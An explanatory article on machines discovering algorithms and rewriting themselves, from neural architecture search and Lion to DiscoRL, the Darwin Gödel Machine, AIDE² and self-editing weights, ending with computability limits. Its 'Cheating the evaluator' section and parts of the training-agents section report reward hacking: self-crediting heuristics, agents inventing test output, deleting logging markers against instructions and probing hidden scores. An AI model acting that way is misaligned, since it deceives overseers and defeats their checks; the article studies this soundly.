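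OpenAI's October release contained another algorithmic claim, this time about multiplying whole numbers. A summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* calls the result "probably the most shocking" of the collection. Karatsuba's method was the first in a long series of improvements. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes time proportional to n log n for numbers with n digits, which many researchers thought was the limit. The new manuscript claims a running time that grows slightly more slowly, again with no practical use.

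The whole release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, produced in an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, and that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but many do not, including those in three manuscripts that OpenAI has since withdrawn because of what Xataka describes as a sign error.

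Human experts make such mistakes too. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) now opens with a notice that its results are flawed and that nobody should use them.

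## Can machines design better learning algorithms?

A better learning algorithm could make further improvements easier to find, which is much less true of a faster way to multiply matrices. People use learning algorithms to make the language models that now do much of the search for new algorithms. If a model designed a better way to train models, its successor might be more capable and so better at designing the next improvement.

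Most learning algorithms today train neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and the gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The simplest update rule, gradient descent, multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. If a weight is 2, its gradient is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

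A machine could improve on this by tuning it, for example by changing the learning rate to 0.05. It could also write code that does the same arithmetic faster, or find a new method, such as a different update rule. People often have to repeat the tuning for each new model. Faster code helps similar models too, but *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can't exceed the limits of the hardware. A new method could help every later model, but only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on models and tasks not used in the search.

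### Searching for network designs

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose architectures for others. Their system trained each of 12,800 proposed architectures on an image-recognition task and rewarded the proposing network for accuracy. The best architecture roughly matched the best human designs, but the search used 800 graphics processors. Later systems such as DARTS reduced the computation by sharing one set of weights among all the candidates.

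In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search contributed. They kept the shared weights and the list of permitted components, but chose architectures at random. On a standard text-prediction task, their best network had a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) On image recognition, random choice gave an average error of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. Most of the credit belonged to the researchers who wrote the list, because they had filled it with components that already worked well, and almost any sensible combination of them made a good network.

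### From basic operations to Lion

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, gave its search much less help. Each candidate program had three short functions, which set up the memory, made a prediction, and updated the memory using the right answer. The search built these functions from a set of about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Starting from empty programs, evolutionary search rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It also found refinements that experts already used, such as averaging the weights from different steps.

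This shows that a search can find real learning algorithms starting from very little, but not that it can go beyond what people know. On small pictures of two kinds of object, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 82% for a simple two-layer network. The image-recognition networks that people had been using for years do far better than both.

The Lion optimiser, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues published in 2023, came from a search that started with a good human design. AdamW, the usual update rule for large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. An evolutionary search altered a program for AdamW and tested the variants on small training tasks. People then removed the redundant steps from the winner. In the result, w is a weight, g is its gradient, m is a running average of past gradients,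 η is the learning rate and λ is a small number that pulls weights towards zero:

1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. new w = w − η × (sign of c + λw)
3. new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Suppose m is 0.5 and g is −2. Then c is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. Its sign is +1, so w falls by η (ignoring the small pull towards zero), even though gradient descent would have raised it. The step would be the same size if c were 0.001 or 1,000. Then m becomes 0.495 − 0.02 = 0.475. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

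Lion's discoverers reported that it could match the standard method's accuracy on one huge image collection with as little as a fifth of the computing. The advantage has not held up well for language models. Jean Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that it disappeared when they trained models on a fixed computing budget and lowered the baseline's learning rate properly by the end. A 2024 comparison from Harvard found that well-tuned versions of Lion and Adam performed about equally well. Lion is also close to Signum, a human-designed rule from 2018, which you get if steps 1 and 3 use the same proportions. So the search found a usable new method that transfers to many tasks, but not one that clearly beats a well-tuned AdamW. Humans designed Muon, which several laboratories have since adopted for large language models.

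### A learning rule found by playing games

In reinforcement learning, people normally decide what the agent should predict. Most game-playing agents predict the total reward still to come and use each prediction to correct the one before. If an agent predicts 10 more points, then scores 2 and now predicts 9 more, it raises its earlier estimate towards 11. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, describes an early attempt to let a machine find both what to predict and how to learn from it. The machine found its rule using toy problems. Agents trained with that rule played Atari games with some success, though not as well as agents trained with the best human-designed rules.

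A larger attempt at Google DeepMind did beat human-designed algorithms. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents the system, called DiscoRL. In DiscoRL, an agent's network chooses moves and also outputs extra numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network reads the agent's recent outputs and rewards and sets a target for each output, and the agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. This second network is the learning rule. DiscoRL adjusts it by gradient descent so that agents trained with it collect more reward. Afterwards the rule stays fixed, and a new agent can use it to learn a new game from scratch.

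Oh and colleagues found that the extra numbers had come to predict useful things that nobody had specified, such as large rewards in the near future and how undecided the agent would be about its moves.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. A reader's summary, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Because the rule was learned from these same games, its score could partly reflect a good fit to Atari.

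The other games are a better test. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, although the search had never used those games. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, its score would have placed third in a 2021 contest with more than 40 teams. A second version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and did better than Disco57 on Crafter. ProcGen was not a fair test of Disco103 because the ProcGen games were among those 103 environments.

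DiscoRL is probably the best evidence so far that a machine can find a new learning method that transfers. But the published tests all use games, and people designed the agent's network and chose the rule's inputs. The rule is also a neural network, so researchers can't write it out in three lines and study it as they can with Lion.

### Deciding how long to think

A language model often does better on a hard problem if it makes several attempts and takes the most common answer. This takes a lot of computation, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write rules for allocating those tokens. Each rule specifies when the model should start another attempt, continue or drop an existing one, or stop and answer.

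Zheng and colleagues' system, AutoTTS, avoids running the language model for every test. They recorded 128 attempts at each problem by each of four small models, then tested candidate rules on the recordings. After five rounds, which took 160 minutes and cost about $40, the agent had a rule that tracks how agreement between the attempts changes. As The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* explains, the rule starts new attempts if agreement stalls, gives more tokens to attempts that match the majority, and drops an attempt that differs from the majority only if it keeps differing for several rounds.

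The headline result is a 69.5% saving in tokens at the same average accuracy, compared with taking the most common of 64 answers. That is an expensive baseline. A human-designed rule called ASC makes one attempt at a time and stops when the majority is clear. These are the average results on two mathematics competitions that the search had not used:

| Model size | 64 answers | ASC | AutoTTS, low-cost setting |
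|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 23.2%, 914,000 tokens | 23.2%, 617,000 | 21.8%, 254,000 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.3%, 1,094,000 | 34.3%, 594,000 | 38.6%, 344,000 |
| 4 billion | 60.1%, 1,128,000 | 60.2%, 333,000 | 59.8%, 349,000 |
| 8 billion | 62.8%, 1,196,000 | 62.8%, 486,000 | 61.1%, 379,000 |

Averaged over the four models, AutoTTS uses about 35% fewer tokens than ASC for about the same accuracy. It is more accurate than ASC only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and on the 4-billion-parameter model ASC is slightly more accurate and uses slightly fewer tokens. The rule transfers to some extent. On a model from another family, it used about half as many tokens as ASC and was nearly as accurate.

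Human constraints also helped. The agent's early proposals had up to ten settings, so Zheng and colleagues required it to control them all through a single one. Without this constraint, the search produced a rule that used a sixth as many tokens, but average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0% because the rule stopped attempts too early. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) extends the approach to users who set their own requirements for accuracy, delay and cost. These methods make a trained model cheaper to use, but they don't change how it learns.

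### Agents that work on training

Anthropic has given successive models a program that trains a small language model and asked them to make it run faster. Its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview. This is impressive programming, but it measures faster implementation, not the design of better learning algorithms. The figure also depends on how slow the original program was. Speeding up one part of a job may save little time overall. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine, for example, cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. A 52-fold gain on a small test program therefore does not show how much faster a whole laboratory can work.

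In another Anthropic project, agents tried to change what a model learns. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes or obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, wrote training programs and shared their results. Each program had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. An evaluator scored the trained model on several tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly suffered.

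For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. Most of the cheating was agents re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every fault, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The result shows that the agents can do a lot of trial and error, but not that they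 have better ideas.

Most of the agents' methods were familiar. To reduce the model's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their programs trained it on better versions of its own answers, building on work from 2023. To reduce power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In two extra runs, a judge accepted only ideas it considered novel. The new methods did at least as well as the familiar ones on the tests the agents were optimising for. In separate behavioural audits, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on agreeing with users' mistakes.

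### Tuning or a new algorithm?

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to find out whether agents change the learning algorithm when they are free to change anything. They took the code of ten research projects, each with its own way of training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours to improve the code, guided by a test that used little compute. The new code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator the agent had never seen scored the result. A score of 0.1 means no change from the original code, and 1.0 is the best value the measure allows.

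Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below the original code. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. A score of 1.0 can be impossible to reach, so these results are better than they look. On one task, a model would have to predict every word of a text with certainty to score 1.0. Chi and colleagues did not test human experts, so the scores can't show whether people would have done better.

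A separate language model sorted the agents' changes and could classify 263 of them. Of these, 141 affected only how the training ran, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 affected how the model learned, by changing the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Agents with stronger underlying models made such changes more often, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the agents' models rather than the changes. The share of changes that affected how the model learned also rose when agents had more time to reason, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

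However, agents can change how a model learns without inventing a new method. One project used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. With the project's original code, the model solved 17% of the test boards. Several agents raised this to 100% by generating boards, labelling the best move at each step and training the model to copy those moves. This was a sensible choice, but learning by imitation is an old idea, and it needs a source of correct moves, which many problems don't have.

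Chi and colleagues also cite a study of autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's setup in which an agent can freely rewrite a small training program. The agent's edits behaved much like tuning, and ordinary tuning software did better. In all these experiments an agent improves another model, whereas the agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) edit their own code.

### Research without a score

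New learning methods often start with an open question, before anyone knows what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. One question was how to detect that new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The other was about the personas that language models adopt. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

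Both rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the data-detection project, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. The reviewer objected that a few failed attempts can't support that conclusion.

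The agents did get warnings. In the same project, the agent put its paper through ten rounds of automated review, and each ended in a weak rejection. It added caveats and narrowed its claims, but never went back to look for a better idea. Both agents left more than half of their running-cost budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team repeated the data-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent found more realistic data and used its whole budget in just over two days.

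Chen and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did much better. Their task was to fix known faults, they could draw on a large literature of possible fixes, and they received a score for each attempt soon after half an hour of training. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and when a disappointing result justified giving up.

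## What happens when a program rewrites itself and tests the result?

Unlike the agents in the last section, a self-modifying program changes its own code, sometimes including the code that decides what to change. Usually nobody can prove in advance that a change will help, so the program tries the new version on test problems and keeps it if it scores well.

Researchers often describe this as recursive self-improvement, meaning that each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. The description fits only if three things are true:

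1. The program keeps the change. A model that answers one question better by working on it for longer is the same model when the next question arrives.
2. The change helps on tasks that played no part in selecting it.
3. The changed program is better than its predecessor at making further changes.

A program can pass the first two parts of this test and fail the third. If it rewrites its sorting routine to run twice as fast, it will sort every new list faster, but it will be no better at finding further improvements unless slow sorting was limiting that search. Testing the third part means giving the old and new versions the same program to improve, on the same budget, and comparing the results.

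### Rules that change rules

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO grew out of the failure of AM, a program he had written in the 1970s to discover mathematical concepts. AM represented each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering old ones. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising alterations. AM started with sets and reached arithmetic, but eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown attributed this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

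Lenat's remedy was to let the program explore heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same way as mathematics. At first, almost every altered heuristic was useless or worse. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one concept often produces another sensible concept, but it has no such closeness to heuristics. He therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, for things like the conditions for using the rule and the action to take. A small change to one slot usually produced a rule that still made sense.

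EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as everything else, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics. In one case, a rule called H12 had often succeeded, so another rule suggested making it more general. EURISKO replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version much more often signalled that it might be relevant, but it was actually relevant no more often than the original, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

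EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into design rules. In the 1981 American tournament, most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

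Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did a lot of the work himself. During 1,300 hours of computing, he went through the results about every 12 hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%.

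EURISKO passes the first part of the test because it kept its new heuristics. The 1982 tournament is reasonable evidence for the second part, since most of the general heuristics EURISKO had found remained valid under the new rules. The evidence for the third part is much weaker. In a simulation of evolving animals, the animals improved quickly when EURISKO's learned heuristics guided the mutations, and hardly at all when the mutations were random. This shows that EURISKO had become better at improving animals, but not that it had become better at improving heuristics.

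When Lenat set EURISKO to work on AM's subject, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, which was what AM had lacked. Lenat had also made the program's control code editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but its changes "always resulted in bugs". By 1987, according to Haase's *Discovery Systems*, the expected generation of automated super-mathematicians had never appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

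### Language models as editors

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an improver, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. An improver is itself a program, so the researchers gave it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver on how much it improved programs for ordinary tasks, and the best improver did the rewriting in the next round.

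The average score rose over successive rounds when the language model was GPT-4, but fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. The loop was the same in both cases, so the result depended on whether the model's edits were good enough to build on. The improver GPT-4 rewrote also beat the original on tasks not used in the search.

This is unusually direct evidence on the third part of the test, because an improver's whole job is to make changes. But the score only measures how well an improver works on ordinary programs. The researchers chose it on the intuition that an improver good at improving ordinary programs would probably be good at improving improvers too.

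The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

The system started with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent examined the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors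 had scored lower than their parents.

The agents gave themselves better tools, such as one that shows or replaces only a few lines of a file. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose between them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Unless the table names another model, the SWE-bench tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot tests used o3-mini.

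| Benchmark used in the search | Final test | Original agent | Best edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Only results on a benchmark the agent wasn't developed on matter for the second part of the test. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent showed only a small gain on SWE-bench.

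For the third part, the most useful comparison is with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its early edits helped, but progress soon tapered off, as we would expect if the edited agents were better editors. It is less clear how long agents could keep getting better at editing, because an obvious handicap, such as being able to replace only whole files, can be removed only once. In another comparison, the system had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder.

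A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the leading commercial agents.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves more coding problems will also be better at editing itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), relies less on this assumption because it rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the problems but its offspring solve 45%, while another solves 45% and its offspring solve 55%. The second is the better one to keep editing, despite its lower score.

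The assumption makes even less sense outside programming, since an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers won't necessarily get better at rewriting code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept part of its editing procedure fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which can edit all of its own code. The agents added a lasting memory and performance tracking to their editing procedure, and these additions also helped in other fields. This is closer to what the third part requires than a higher coding score is.

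### Eight days of rewriting

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post, called it "The First Real Evidence of Self-Improving AI". Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes each improved agent as taking over the next round of research.

Weco's own preprint, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describes something more limited. Each improved agent became the code that the next round edited, but a separate production agent did the editing for all eight days. Weco's engineers had developed that editor over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it edited started as a simplified relative of the editor and ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash.

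The system gave each version a fixed budget for a set of programming and machine-learning tasks. One set of scores was available to the version while it worked, and a second, hidden set determined its grade. Of 99 proposed rewrites, seven beat the best grade so far, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same scale. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

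According to Noqta, the final version had a new way of choosing which draft solution to work on, and its prompts were a sixteenth of their original size. It used the saved tokens for more attempts.

The gains carried over well to unseen tasks. The final version matched or beat the production agent on four separate benchmarks. In weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search, both rewritten agents that Weco tested found the same kind of change to the forecasting program's calculations in all three attempts, while the production agent found a comparable one at most once. However, the weather result comes from a single task.

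Weco tested the third part by letting one of the rewritten agents do the editing. Noqta reports that it levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but had no statistically significant advantage in the end. The preprint reaches the same conclusion and explains that random variation builds up across the two levels and that more runs would have cost too much. AIDE² therefore passes the first two parts, and the third is undecided. Weco wrote in its July report, "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

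### Changing the model itself

All these systems change the code around a language model and leave its weights alone. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues instead had an open model with 27 billion weights edit itself. They gave it access to its weights and its graded answers to practice math problems, and let it run itself up to 20 times. They blocked all the usual training methods, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly.

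One tool given to the model weakens part of what a layer contributes. Each layer adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state. If a layer would have added (3, 4), and the model halves its effect in the direction (1, 0), the layer adds (1.5, 4) instead. The model can compare its internal states on different texts to find a direction that seems connected with a fault, weaken the layer's effect in that direction, and test the edit.

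The main fault was that many answers never finished. In one, the model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8% and left fewer answers unfinished. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and every session started again from the original weights, so Huxiu inaccurately describes this work as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. The unedited model made all the changes, including the best one, which came in the eighth session. Fan and colleagues' result passes the first two parts of the test, but they did not try the third, which is to have an edited model edit itself again.

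The size of the model mattered, much as it had for the Self-Taught Optimizer. In the same family, a model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they reduced its score to zero. A model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also replaced eight rows of weights with random numbers in a copy of the largest model, which could then solve almost nothing. The undamaged model found the fault and wrote new values that restored the copy to 83% of its original accuracy on image tasks, although it had tested the repair only on mathematics.

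### Cheating the evaluator

A program that keeps any change that raises its score will also keep changes that raise the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it is especially hard to prevent when the program can edit the scoring code.

Lenat's program EURISKO wrote its own heuristics and rated their value. One of the first, H59, soon had a value of 999 out of 1,000, but Lenat couldn't see why. When he watched it run, he found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard he might add, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it. Another rule called for deleting all machine-written heuristics, but it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

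Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some agents wrote text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run, then treated it as evidence that their code worked. The researchers asked the system to reduce this behaviour, and used markers in the logs to tell real tool output from invented output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The archive holds every version of the code, so the researchers could trace the change.

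Keeping the scoring code and the right answers out of the program's reach is not always enough to prevent cheating. In a project on agents that do safety research, Anthropic removed the answers from the workspace and had the agents send their predictions to a separate computer for scoring. The agents could still learn a lot about the hidden answers by submitting many guesses and watching the score. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

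A program can also adapt to its test questions without doing anything that looks like cheating. In a deliberately harsh experiment, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) used the same 20 questions to propose changes to an agent and to decide which ones to keep. After ten rounds, the agent's average score on those questions had risen by more than 24 points. On 100 other questions, the average rose by 5 points after the first round, then fell to 2 points below where it started.

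AIDE² used hidden scores to guard against both problems. Weco then measured reward hacking on separate tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors. In the preprint, the rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the production agent. Noqta's description of the July report gives a somewhat larger improvement, with rates of 63%, 34% and 42% respectively. The rewritten agents had added instructions against overfitting and checks on their own output without being asked, but they still cheated in about a third of cases.

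*RRSI* (2026) restricts the search itself. Its system limits how much each rewrite can change, rejects changes that seem to exploit a particular benchmark, and removes those that add cost for little benefit. Huxiu reports that these restrictions raised scores on unfamiliar benchmarks by up to 4.3 points and cut token use by about 30%, compared with the same search without them.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves an agent without using task scores. ELITE makes several versions of the agent, each with a different improvement. It then compares their code and writes a new agent that combines the compatible ideas, checking only that the result runs properly. According to Huxiu, this raised the agent's score on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel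 Machine 88.3%, but both took several times as long. Because ELITE chooses changes without a task score, it can't exploit one, but it also can't detect when a sensible-looking change makes the agent worse.

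## Is there a best algorithm, and could a machine find it?

When a search for better algorithms levels off, it may have found the best one or just be stuck. For short sorting programs, Ullrich and Hack could tell which, because their search accounted for every possible program of the relevant length. No method can do this for programs in general, a result that builds on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936.

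### What no program can decide

Turing's theorem is about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program gives an answer only if it does stop. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program ever stops. The answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

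To see why no program can solve the halting problem in every case, suppose that one could, and call it H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, whose input is the text of any program P:

1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when P's input is its own text.
2. If H's answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is no, D stops.

Now suppose D runs with its own text as the input. If D stops, H's answer must have been no, which was wrong. If D never stops, H's answer must have been yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

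For many particular programs, we can tell whether they will stop. AlphaDev's sorting routines have no loops, so they always stop. On a computer with limited memory, even a program with loops must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle we can find out which by waiting. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the wait could be impractically long.

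In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. One such question is whether a program sorts lists correctly. Given any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a standard method. The new program sorts correctly only if P stops. A perfect test for correct sorting would therefore solve the halting problem.

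It follows that no evaluator can correctly accept or reject every candidate program. A search can still work if its evaluator never accepts a wrong program. For example, DeepMind's quantum-circuit agents had to submit a proof with each circuit. However, an evaluator that requires proofs also rejects correct candidates if nobody has found a proof.

A compiler that always produced the shortest possible program would solve the halting problem too. If a program with no input or output never stops, it does the same as a single instruction that jumps to itself, so the compiler would have to reduce it to that instruction. If such a program does stop, the compiler couldn't do this without changing the program's behaviour. The compiler's output would therefore show whether the original program stops. Computer scientists jokingly call this a full employment theorem for compiler writers, since every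 correct compiler leaves some programs longer than necessary.

### The shortest program

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

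A computer can find ever lower upper limits on an object's complexity by running all the short programs side by side and noting which ones output the object. But it can't tell in general when it has reached the true value, because a shorter program that is still running might output the object later. Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the shortest program for an algorithm's whole task is even harder to find. No number of trial runs can establish that a program gives the right answer for every input. A computer can, however, find upper limits again if we count only programs that provably do the same as the original.

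Gregory Chaitin found that proofs have a limit of their own. He called a program elegant if no shorter one has the same output. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can list all its theorems one after another. Suppose that a program of N characters in the language LISP can list the theorems of some theory. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin shows that this theory cannot prove any particular program longer than N + 410 characters to be elegant. The argument goes like this:

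1. Write a program that goes through the theorems until it finds a proof that some program longer than N + 410 characters is elegant.
2. Have it run that longer program and output the result.
3. The searching program is N + 410 characters long, because N characters list the theorems and 410 do everything else.
4. It has the same output as the longer program, which therefore isn't elegant.

If the theory proves only true statements, the search runs forever without finding such a theorem. *The Limits of Mathematics* notes that there are only finitely many programs of up to N + 410 characters, so the theory can prove only finitely many to be elegant. Yet infinitely many elegant programs exist, since every output has at least one. The number 410 has no deep significance, and the tutorial version of *The Limits of Mathematics* uses 419. Adding axioms raises the limit by only about their length.

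This doesn't conflict with Ullrich and Hack's minimum for sorting programs, which covers only short, loop-free programs with a small instruction set. But an elegant program has to be shorter than every other program that produces the same output, including ones that run for billions of years before producing it.

### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, finds fast solutions without anyone deciding in advance which program is best. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right.

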